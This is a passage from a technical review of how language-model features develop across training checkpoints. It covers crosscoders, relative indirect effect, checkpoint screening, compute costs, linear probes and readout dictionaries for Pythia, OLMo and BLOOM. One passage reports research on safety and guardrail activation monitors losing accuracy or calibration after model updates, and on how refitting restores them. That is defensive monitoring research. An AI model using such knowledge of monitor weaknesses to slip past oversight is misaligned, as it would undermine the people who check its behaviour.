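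To test how much the number of checkpoints matters, they trained a crosscoder with 24,576 features on every other checkpoint of this set, 16 in all. By the earlier operation count, this reduces the compute from 6.6% of pretraining compute to 3.3%. The overall results were nearly identical, with the same two groups of features but less detail about timing. However, they only compared plots of decoder norms over training and didn't match individual features between the two crosscoders. The result therefore supports using 16 checkpoints to study general trends, but doesn't show that a particular feature would have the same history. Timing can also become much less precise. If the selection starts at step 0, it skips step 1,000, so the sharp change of direction there could only be placed somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000.

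*Learning to Read Out* uses the same kind of schedule for dictionaries of Pythia's readout, and tests it on eight checkpoints that the schedule skips, from step 10,000 to step 123,000. For each one, it builds an encoder and decoder by blending those of the two nearest fitted checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, explained variance came within 0.011 of the level for fitted checkpoints. This suggests that after step 10,000, blending neighbouring dictionaries captures most of what a dictionary fitted at a skipped checkpoint would capture. The test doesn't cover the first 10,000 steps, when the readout changes fastest, and it concerns weights rather than activations.

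The same test on Pythia-1B found an unusual checkpoint at step 116,000, where the dictionary fits the readout less well than usual. A direct blend of the readouts at steps 102,000 and 116,000 explains only 36% of the variance at step 113,000. Step 116,000 is on the schedule, but the nearest scheduled checkpoints are 14,000 steps before and after it, so a researcher could easily mistake one odd checkpoint for a long phase of training. Comparing it with the public checkpoints at steps 115,000 and 117,000 would take little compute and show whether the oddity is limited to that checkpoint.

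Studies with less expensive measurements also use schedules:

- *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which examines how attention resolves ambiguous words, covers all 154 checkpoints only for the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million weights, and 20 checkpoints for the others.
- *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models.
- *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens.

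With logarithmic spacing over that range, each checkpoint has seen about 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before. This covers the beginning well, but the last gap alone contains 60% of training. Ge and colleagues avoid such a large gap by spacing their late checkpoints almost evenly.

### Screening for changes

A fixed schedule can select checkpoints from periods when little changes. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut instead looked for changes before choosing checkpoints. They studied three models with about 1 billion weights each: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B (from the Allen Institute for AI) and BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model.

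They measured accuracy on subject–verb agreement across the checkpoints. For example, a model should give "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The octopi". The examples for Pythia and OLMo came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that test English grammar, and those for BLOOM came from its multilingual counterpart, MultiBLiMP. They also measured the cosine similarity between the middle-layer activations of every pair of checkpoints, averaged over the same examples. Low similarity between two periods suggests that the model's representation changed between them.

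| Model | Chosen checkpoints, in tokens seen | What the measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | Accuracy rises from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion, with a smaller turn at 1 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | Accuracy jumps at 2 billion, shifts again at 4 billion and mostly levels off near 33 billion |
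| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | Accuracy jumps at 6 billion, by different amounts in different languages, and levels off after 55 billion |

The Pythia labels seem to count 2 million tokens per step, so they would correspond to steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. The last checkpoint for each model comes long after accuracy stopped rising. Bayazit and colleagues included it to see the fully trained model, and because the activations were still changing.

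This screening takes very little compute. BLiMP supplied 3,577 examples of about ten tokens each, so each checkpoint processes about 36,000 tokens. Training a crosscoder takes 400 million tokens per checkpoint, about 11,000 times as many. Measuring the loss on ordinary text takes longer than the screening. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) describes 572 such evaluations, one for each of 143 checkpoints of the four smallest models then in the Pythia suite. They probably took a few hundred A100-hours in total, but possibly fewer than 100. At 100 hours, each evaluation would have taken about ten minutes.

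### Crosscoders for two or three checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues then trained crosscoders on neighbouring pairs of the chosen checkpoints and, for each model, on the last three together. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and trained on 400 million tokens. For Pythia and OLMo, these tokens came from the model's own pretraining data, and for BLOOM they came from text with a similar mix of languages. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

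They tested the crosscoders by replacing the middle layer's activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss increased:

| Checkpoints | Active features per token | Dead features | Increase in loss at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 128M, 1B | 88 | 9 | 0.00, 0.07 |
| Pythia 1B, 4B | 214 | 1 | 0.05, 0.18 |
| Pythia 4B, 286B | 190 | 9 | 0.15, 0.48 |
| Pythia 1B, 4B, 286B | 215 | 19 | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
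| OLMo 4B, 33B, 3,048B | 225 | 101 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM 6B, 55B, 341B | 118 | 19 | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

The small increases in loss at early checkpoints are weak evidence that the crosscoder reconstructs the model well, because an undertrained model already has a high loss and a poor reconstruction raises it less. At Pythia's final checkpoint, the increase of 0.54 is about as large as the damage that Stecher and colleagues caused by deleting about 50 long-lived features from Pythia-410M. The crosscoder therefore misses a good deal of what the finished model uses, and any feature history drawn from it covers only the part of the model it captured.

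### Relative indirect effect

A decoder norm shows how strongly a feature is present at a checkpoint, but not whether the model relies on it for a task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore introduced the relative indirect effect, or RelIE, which compares how much a feature matters to the task at each checkpoint. It starts from the model's preference for the wrong answer:

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

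The indirect effect of a feature at checkpoint *c* is the change in *m* when the feature's strength is set to zero:

$$IE^{c} = m^{c}_{\text{feature deleted}} - m^{c}_{\text{original}}$$

A positive value means that the feature was helping the model choose the correct answer. RelIE divides the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder:

$$RelIE^{c} = \frac{|IE^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |IE^{c'}|}$$

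Suppose deleting a feature changes *m* by 0.6 at the first checkpoint, 0.3 at the second and 0.1 at the third. Its RelIE values are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For a pair of checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues report only the later checkpoint's share. They assign a feature to the earlier checkpoint if this share is below 0.3 and to the later one if it is above 0.7. Otherwise, they call the feature shared.

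Deleting thousands of features one by one would be slow, so they estimated all the effects together with integrated gradients. This method measures how sensitive *m* is to each feature at ten points between zero and its actual strength, then multiplies the average by the full change in the feature's strength. The number of passes through the model doesn't depend on the number of features.

RelIE can exaggerate differences between checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues set effects below 0.1 to zero, so a feature with an effect of 0.11 at one checkpoint and 0.09 at another appears to matter only at the first. The formula also drops the sign of each effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can look the same as one that helps at both.

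To validate the measure, they deleted the ten most important features for each of four agreement tasks, one at a time, and compared the damage at the two checkpoints of a pair. They then calculated how well the ranking by actual damage agreed with the ranking by RelIE, and with a ranking by relative decoder norm:

| Pair | Rank correlation with decoder norms | Rank correlation with RelIE |
|---|---|---|
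| Pythia 128M, 1B | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 1B, 4B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 4B, 286B | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| OLMo 2B, 4B | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 4B, 33B | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 33B, 3,048B | 0.80 | 0.93 |

RelIE had an advantage in this test because it estimates the effects of the same deletions. The high correlations mainly show that the estimate is accurate for the features it ranks highest. The decoder norm results are more surprising. On one task, the correlation for Pythia's earliest pair was only 0.32, so a feature's norm at that stage is a poor indicator of how much the model uses it.

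### From word endings to grammar

In Pythia-1B, the important features at 1 billion tokens mostly respond to particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans", or to single nouns, such as "woman". By 4 billion tokens, some respond to groups of words, such as plural nouns for people. The final checkpoint has features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance".

Features kept changing after accuracy levelled off. Pythia's last two checkpoints shared most of their most important features, but each also had many of its own. OLMo showed a similar progression over a longer period.

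Early in training, BLOOM's features were often specific to one language. At 6 billion tokens, it had a separate feature for English main verbs, though its punctuation features already worked across languages. Later checkpoints relied more on shared features, including one for relative pronouns such as "que" and "who". Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important features each pair of languages shared. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its initial level by 341 billion. Accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints, so it wouldn't have revealed this change alone. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and much of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation.

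The general trend towards more abstract features agrees with the results of Ge and colleagues. The evidence for individual features is weaker. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand, without seeing the RelIE values, and many features had no recognisable function. Abstraction is also incomplete at the end of training, since two of the nine features listed as specific to Pythia's final checkpoint respond to line breaks.

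Some apparent changes may be artifacts of the crosscoder. Bayazit and colleagues used the original type, whose simple sparsity penalty can split a shared feature into two checkpoint-specific ones, as Minder and colleagues found. The list for OLMo contains one detector of regular plural nouns that matters only at 4 billion tokens and another that matters only at 33 billion. The model may have replaced one with the other, or the crosscoder may have split a single feature. RelIE scores each dictionary entry separately, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

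### The cost of covering every pair

Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder takes about 6 hours on one A100 for a pair and 12 hours for a triplet. Biderman and colleagues report 4,830 A100-hours for training Pythia-1B, so the cost of different choices is easy to compare:

| Comparisons for Pythia-1B | Number | A100-hours | Share of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three chosen pairs and one triplet | 4 | 30 | 0.6% |
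| The same with three seeds | 12 | 90 | 1.9% |
| Every pair of adjacent checkpoints | 153 | about 920 | 19% |
| Every possible pair | 11,781 | about 70,700 | 1,460% |

These hours roughly match the earlier formula. For one layer, 16,384 features and 400 million tokens, the formula gives a compute requirement of 0.11% of pretraining for a pair, and six hours out of 4,830 is 0.12%.

According to the formula, about 80% of this compute goes to harvesting. For anyone who wants every possible pair, it therefore makes sense to save each checkpoint's activations and reuse them in all 153 pairs that include it. This would reduce the total from about 13 times the pretraining compute to 2.7 times, but would take about 250 TB of disk space.

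Covering all the adjacent pairs looks feasible at 19%, but it wouldn't give continuous feature histories, because each crosscoder has its own numbering. The feature for "-ans", for example, is number 14897 in the crosscoder for 128 million and 1 billion tokens, 12685 in the one for 1 and 4 billion, and 1067 in the triplet crosscoder. A researcher would have to match features again at every checkpoint shared by two pairs. By the operation count, a single crosscoder of the same width for all 154 checkpoints would take half as much compute, because the pairs process nearly every checkpoint twice. But it would probably need more than 16,384 features.

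### Features between the chosen checkpoints

A feature that appears and disappears between two chosen checkpoints will not show up in the results. With checkpoints 14,000 steps apart, a feature that exists for 5,000 steps at a random time has a 36% chance of being present at one of them. This also affects estimates of how long features last, since short-lived features are the most likely to be missed.

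The gap is much wider in Bayazit and colleagues' selection of Pythia checkpoints. Its last two, at steps 2,000 and 143,000, have 140 public checkpoints between them. If Pythia-1B develops like Pythia-6.9B, most of its induction features appear in this gap. Comparing the two checkpoints would show that the features had formed, but not when or in what order.

The choice of checkpoints can reverse the apparent direction of a change. In the crosscoder for 1 and 4 billion tokens, a feature for "woman" has a RelIE of 0.28, so it seems to belong to the earlier checkpoint. A similar feature in the triplet has values of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, which suggests that its importance fell and then partly recovered. A researcher with only the first pair would conclude that the model had stopped relying on the feature, while one with only the first and last checkpoints would miss the dip.

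If a feature appears once and then stays, a researcher can find when it appeared without fitting a dictionary to every checkpoint in the gap. Testing the middle checkpoint, for example with a probe, shows which half to search next. Repeating this takes at most eight tests for 140 checkpoints. But the method assumes a single change, so it could give a misleading date for a feature like the one for "woman".

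### Changes that a screen misses

A benchmark can detect changes only in the skill it tests. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, or 45% of training, the accuracy of Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data. Smaller models mostly didn't show this effect. In Pythia-1B, agreement accuracy had levelled off by step 2,000. If the larger models learn agreement as early, choosing checkpoints by agreement accuracy would give no reason to examine step 65,000.

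A smooth overall loss curve can also hide sudden improvements in particular skills, according to work by Kangaslahti and colleagues cited in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Breaking the loss down by type of example reveals these improvements and adds little compute, because the same evaluation supplies the loss on every token. Accuracy can also lag behind what the model already encodes, as the next section explains.

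Activation similarity depends less on a particular skill, but it can miss large changes. If 93% of an activation's squared length lies along one direction that stays the same between two checkpoints, the cosine similarity would still be 0.93 even if the rest of the activation turned at right angles to its old direction. Removing the shared direction first would make the screen more sensitive. A harmless rotation of the whole representation can also lower the similarity.

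Other measurements could supplement these two. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measures how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy and how quickly the variance falls off from the largest direction to the smaller ones. Both follow a three-phase pattern during pretraining that is similar across layers, so a researcher could choose at least one checkpoint from each phase. A sudden drop in the effective number of dimensions would also have signalled the collapse in layer 11 of Pythia-160M before anyone fitted an SAE to it.

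Some differences between a mid-run checkpoint and the final model may come from the falling learning rate rather than the additional text. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints consistently performed worse, both on general tasks and in mathematics. The shorter runs had completed their learning-rate schedules, in which weight updates shrink towards the end, while the checkpoints came from partway through theirs. Including several checkpoints from the last part of the run makes it easier to see when differences from the final model arise.

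### The supply of checkpoints

Researchers can only choose among the checkpoints that developers publish. When Biderman and colleagues released Pythia in 2023, they counted 8 checkpoints for BLOOM, 30 for GPT-Neo and 2 for OPT, using the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family. Ge and colleagues later considered BLOOM and OLMo 2 for their crosscoders, but rejected both because the models' checkpoints started too late to show the transition around step 1,000. BLOOM also had too few checkpoints.

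Bayazit and colleagues could use BLOOM and the first version of OLMo because they were studying later development, specifically how features become shared between languages and how they change over trillions of tokens. They preferred the first OLMo-1B because it had more frequent checkpoints than its successor.

Early coverage still varies greatly among newer models:

| Model | Year | First public checkpoint after step 0 | Tokens seen by then |
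|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2023 | step 1 | 2 million |
| TinyLlama | 2024 | step 5,000 | 10 billion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2024 | step 150 | about 1 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B, original run | 2025 | step 10,000 | 21 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | step 40,000 | 94 billion |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2025 | step 1,000 | about 4 billion |

In Pythia, the sharp change in feature directions happens after about 2 billion tokens. Of the newer models in the table, only OLMo 2 7B has a checkpoint that early. *Learning to Read Out* therefore chose it as a second model family rather than OLMo 3, which has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000.

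The OLMo models are more useful than Pythia for studying later training. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 public checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B, which trained on 4 trillion tokens. According to Ai2's *OLMo* repository, the OLMo 2 checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, but 267 checkpoints are too few for that spacing over a run of about 1.9 million steps. OLMo 3 has checkpoints from all three stages of its training, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 of them. Researchers can therefore study how features change when the mix of training text changes, which Pythia's single-stage training doesn't allow.

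More small models are also becoming available, and not only from the PolyPythias runs. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, again requires entrants to submit intermediate checkpoints, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). But the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still names Pythia and OLMo as the suites that make this research possible.

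If early checkpoints are missing, researchers can repeat the start of the training run. Ai2 has done this for OLMo 2 1B, starting from the original random weights. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* warns that the results may differ slightly from the first run because training isn't fully deterministic. Both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so researchers can measure any difference.

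The same approach would fill the gaps in Pythia around step 1,000. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports about 1,140 A100-hours for training Pythia-160M. The first 2,000 steps are 1.4% of the run and would take about 16 A100-hours. A researcher could save a checkpoint every 50 steps and compare the new run with the public checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Fitting a dictionary to every new checkpoint would still take a lot of compute, but the researcher could screen them first.

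## Probes and weight-based dictionaries as cheaper measurements

If a researcher already knows what property to look for, a linear probe can test for it at every public checkpoint with far less compute than a dictionary fitted to the model's activations. A dictionary fitted to the model's weights also takes little compute and can find features nobody specified in advance, but so far it covers only the readout.

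### The cost of a probe

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 labelled sentences of 50 tokens each and wants to test all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model. That is 500,000 tokens per checkpoint and 77 million in total. A forward pass takes a third as many operations per token as pretraining, so the share of pretraining compute is

$$\frac{77\text{ million}}{3\times 300\text{ billion}} \approx 0.009\%$$

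In Pythia-160M, a probe for a yes-or-no property has 769 weights. Fitting one at each of the 12 layers of every checkpoint, with 100 passes over the sentences, takes less than a thousandth of the compute of the model's forward passes. Saving one activation per sentence for every layer and checkpoint takes 28 GB.

Downloading checkpoints can take longer than running them. Each copy of Pythia-6.9B is about 14 GB, so all 154 come to 2.1 TB. An H100 at half its peak speed could run the 500,000 tokens through one copy in about 13 seconds, but downloading that copy over a 1-gigabit connection would take nearly two minutes. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed public Pythia and OLMo checkpoints on eight H100s and report that downloads took most of the time. A laptop can be enough for probing, as in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates,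 Fragility Resolves*, where Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and 20 of OLMo-3 7B on a MacBook in about six hours.

Controls and repeated fits add little to the compute that probing takes. Five-fold cross-validation, five settings, five seeds and a control with shuffled labels together multiply the number of fits by 250, but fitting would still take only about a sixth as much compute as the forward passes. Using more text makes a bigger difference. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses up to a million labels per probe. At 50 tokens per label, running that much text through every Pythia checkpoint would take 0.9% of pretraining compute, and more if each property needs its own text.

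Probes lose their advantage when a researcher trains one for every dictionary feature. Probes for *F* features have *dF* weights in total, as many as an SAE's encoder, so they take half as many operations per token as the full SAE. Ge and colleagues trained a probe for every feature to check their decoder norms, but only for their smallest crosscoder. Rare features also require a lot of text. To collect 100 examples of a feature that fires once in a million tokens, a researcher has to run 100 million tokens through each checkpoint. Doing this for all 154 checkpoints takes 1.7% of pretraining compute.

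A broad probing study can use far more compute than the minimum. For *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-weight model that fills in masked words, and saved about 62 checkpoints per run. They estimate that all their probing used 345 kWh of electricity, half as much as one pretraining run and about 8% as much as all their pretraining. They used five collections of tests, some of which score a sentence by masking one word at a time, with a separate forward pass for each word.

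### What probes show about training

Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa acquired linguistic knowledge first. Linear classifiers for labels such as parts of speech made 97% of their improvement within the first 20% of RoBERTa's training. Scores on most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to get that far, and most reasoning tests showed little learning. The order stayed the same when they changed the training text. However, the model had to fill in a blank on the tests of facts, so those tests measured what it could output, not what a classifier could read from its activations. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the delay, because scores on many grammar tests that didn't use a classifier also improved early.

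Probe accuracy often stops being informative long before training ends. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman". By step 4,000 of OLMo-2 1B, the probes averaged about 95% accuracy across layers, and that figure hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps. As a more sensitive measure, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to make the probes fail. This amount kept changing later in training, but a fixed amount of noise disturbs large activations less, and most of the late change disappeared once the noise was scaled to each layer's activations.

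Probe error takes longer to level off for harder properties. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the error of probes on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.105 at the end of the second.

The labels determine what a probe finds, which can be narrower than what the researcher intended. In the pairs above, a single loaded word reveals the label, and probes could already detect it at step 1,000. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to protect someone or to humiliate them. Probes for these pairs reached the same accuracy threshold only around step 5,000. A researcher with only the first set would have dated "moral representation" about 4,000 steps too early.

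A probe also can't find a property that nobody thought of. Paulo and Belrose's SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, which people are unlikely to label data for. A set of probes also can't show how many features a model gained or lost over a period, except among the properties it covers.

### Fixed and refitted probes

A researcher can fit a probe once and apply it unchanged to other checkpoints, or fit a new one each time. When a fixed probe fails, its scores don't distinguish a loss of information from a change in the direction that represents it. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the model represents French text as (1, 0) and all other text as (−1, 0). A probe that uses only the first number separates them perfectly. If a later checkpoint uses (0, 1) and (0, −1) instead, the probe scores both as 0 and its accuracy falls to chance, although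 a refitted probe would still be perfect. If the later checkpoint represents all text as (0, 0), the fixed probe produces the same scores, and a refitted probe fails too.

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a fixed probe with a refitted one on OLMo-3 7B during 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, and the probe had to identify one name's task. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% with the fixed probe and to 79.2% with the refitted one, so refitting recovered about half of the drop. They warn that this doesn't cleanly divide the drop into rotation and missing information, since a linear probe may miss information that is still present.

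Duan (2026) reports in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that fine-tuning usually moves the information a probe reads without destroying it. Duan fitted safety probes to two chat models, applied them after various updates, and measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with small add-on weights, but in only 2% after compression to fewer bits. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, as did a correction that aligns the new activations with the old ones. The correction needs no labels, so it could suit a checkpoint study with few labelled examples.

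Sometimes only the probe's threshold is wrong. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that after some updates, refitting the probe typically changed AUC by no more than 0.01, but the fixed threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate. Much of the problem came from a shift in the average activation. Subtracting each checkpoint's average activation before applying a fixed probe is an easy precaution.

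All of this evidence comes from models that had finished pretraining. Most feature directions turn by nearly 90 degrees between early Pythia checkpoints, and this rotation alone would probably make a fixed probe fail. Refitting a probe takes so little compute that saving compute is not a reason to keep it fixed. A fixed probe is still useful alongside a refitted one, because a gap in performance between the two suggests that the direction has moved.

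### Control tasks and untrained models

A refitted probe might succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading an answer that the model has worked out. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a test for this. The researcher gives every word a random label, so that "love", for instance, always has label 17. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, selectivity is then

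$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes of similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues saw an extreme case in a pilot study, where small neural network probes scored close to their best even on a RoBERTa with random weights. Such a probe would score almost the same throughout training.

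*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in a control task it has only one label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. Accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task therefore measure different kinds of difficulty, and selectivity, the gap between them, works better as a warning sign than as a precise correction. A checkpoint study also has to refit the control probe at every checkpoint, because individual words may become easier or harder to identify during training.

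A study also needs the comparison with step 0, because shuffled labels don't reveal what the network could do before training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations of one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one, using activations at the end of the prompt. In the untrained OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. The shuffled-label control alone would have suggested that the model had learned something before training began.

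*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports that probes for one geometric property scored 0.72 to 0.74 on trained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on untrained ones, so training accounted for very little of the result.

### Information that the model doesn't yet express

Probes often detect information before the model uses it to give the right answer. For example, suppose the last hidden state is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (1, −1) after a singular one, so a probe can tell them apart perfectly from the second entry. The model prefers "are" to "is" when the hidden state has a positive dot product with the "are" readout row minus the "is" row. If that difference is (−2, 1), the dot product is −1 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones, so the model always chooses "is". If the readout later changes so that the difference is (0, 1), the dot products become 1 and −1 and every answer is correct,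 even though the hidden states haven't changed.

*Learning to Read Out* compares probes on the last hidden state with the model's own choice between two verb forms. Chance is 50% for both:

| Model and sentence type | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Model, step 2,000 | Model, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
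| Pythia-6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |

For the simpler sentences, the model caught up with the probe by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested, so the delay could be up to about 500 steps. But when the model had to choose between "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model improved together. On another task, working out who receives an object, the probe already scored about 92% on the untrained Pythia-6.9B, so its early lead is little evidence of learning.

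Rubin and colleagues found a longer delay. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while OLMo 3 32B answered at chance. The finished base model reached 89.6% when they altered the activations at layer 0, but only 37.7% when they altered them at layer 6. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, also reports that probes detected task information before behaviour improved in small transformers and three Pythia models.

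Ravulapalli and Chadha are more cautious about the timing and the cause. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap between probe and output grew during training, but they didn't detect a difference in when the two started to improve. They also show that the readout can keep the information even when the answer is wrong. In the example above, the scores of −1 and −3 still distinguish plural from singular, but the model's cutoff is in the wrong place. They trained one decoder on Pythia-1.4B's final hidden state and another on its scores for the candidate answers. The hidden state had no detectable advantage on the finished model's errors, though with only 20 training examples per answer, the test could have missed a modest one.

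*Learning to Read Out* tests how much the readout contributes by combining one checkpoint's hidden states with another's readout. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss of Pythia-1B's step-256 states by 1.50 nats. But only 2.3% of that text is English, and on English the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats. The readout clearly lags behind the hidden states on some text, but the average exaggerates the lag for English, which makes up most of Pythia's training data.

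The verb results are mixed too. Pythia-1B's final readout raised accuracy on step-1,000 states from 80% to 92.5%, but rotating it to align with the step-1,000 readout cut accuracy to 56.6%. On Pythia-6.9B's step-512 states, no intermediate readout did better than chance. A slow readout therefore can't fully explain the gap, and the hidden states probably had to change as well.

### Fitting a dictionary to the readout

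*Learning to Read Out* also introduces a way to follow the readout itself, called parameter-trajectory crosscoding. It works like the crosscoder of Ge and colleagues, but its training examples are the vocabulary's tokens instead of activations from text:

1. Take the readout matrix from each of 32 checkpoints. In Pythia-160M it has 50,304 rows, one per vocabulary entry, with 768 numbers each.
2. At each checkpoint, subtract the average row and rescale the rest, so that overall growth doesn't dominate the result.
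3. Train the crosscoder to rebuild each token's 32 rows. Each token has one strength per feature, shared by all checkpoints.

Each feature is therefore a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. If the hidden state points along that direction, the scores of all those tokens rise. Each token keeps the same row index throughout training, so rows can be matched across checkpoints without running any text through the model.

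Training passes over the vocabulary 300 times, or about 15 million examples, compared with the 800 million tokens Ge and colleagues used. By the earlier formula, a 24,576-feature dictionary for Pythia-160M takes 0.07% of pretraining compute, while an activation crosscoder of the same size takes 6.6%, including harvesting. For Pythia-6.9B, the input data shrinks from 210 TB of activations to 26 GB of readout rows.

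The saving in actual running time is smaller. The Pythia-160M fits took 4 to 24 GPU-hours, roughly 0.4% to 2% of the GPU-hours for pretraining. The memory problem also remains, since the dictionary for Pythia-6.9B has as many weights as the activation crosscoder. The researchers split the dictionary across four processors.

| Model | Features | Explained variance | Average active features |
|---|---|---|---|
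| Pythia-160M | 24,576 | 0.920 | 287 |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.861 | 517 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 0.808 | 742 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32,768 | 0.853 | 558 |

These scores come from the rows the dictionaries were trained on, and Pythia-160M has only about two rows per feature, so the scores don't show how well the features would describe new tokens. Each row also needs hundreds of features, while Ge and colleagues' activation crosscoders for Pythia-160M used around 50. Replacing Pythia-1B's final readout with its reconstruction left the top prediction unchanged 70% of the time and raised the loss by 0.23 nats.

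The researchers compared a shared dictionary for Pythia-160M with 32 separate SAEs, each with 8,192 features. The shared dictionary and the full set of SAEs each have about 403 million weights. The shared dictionary explained 0.776 of the variance with 204 active features, while the SAEs explained 0.729 to 0.824, depending on the checkpoint, with 925 to 1,150 active features. The shared dictionary therefore gave much sparser descriptions with similar accuracy, and its feature numbering stayed the same across checkpoints. Because the two used different settings, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

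In the previous section's test on skipped checkpoints, blending the readout matrices without any dictionary generally worked better than blending the dictionary's encoders and decoders. The good result after step 10,000 may therefore mostly reflect how smoothly the readout changes by then.

### When the readout reorganises

The researchers combined six measurements, including changes in decoder norms and directions, to find when the readout changes most. In all three Pythia models, the combined score peaks between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. This range overlaps with the sharp change in activation features around step 1,000. In OLMo-2-7B, the peak falls between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it isn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

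The timing doesn't depend much on the dictionary. Of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different sizes, penalties and seeds, 20 gave the same window. When the readout is measured without a dictionary, its largest movement comes slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512. Probes on the readout rows of Pythia-160M also show that word categories, such as animal nouns, become readable at about this time. All 35 categories tested had passed the threshold by step 1,000.

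Individual feature histories are far less stable. In Pythia-160M dictionaries with 8,192 features, fewer than 1% of features persisted throughout training when the sparsity penalty was weak, compared with 83% when it was strong. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features in the main dictionary faded early, but only 0.02% did in a dictionary fitted from step 256 onwards. Each comparison used a single model, so the number of persistent or fading features partly reflects the dictionary's settings.

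### Changing the readout's learning rate

The timing of the reorganisation suggests that the readout's own learning speed may affect when a model expresses what it encodes. To test this, the researchers trained four models with 31 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate:

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Gap between probe and model closes by | Final loss (nats) |
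|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times normal | 128 | step 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | step 1,024 | 3.38 |
| 4 times normal | 32 | step 1,024 | 3.37 |

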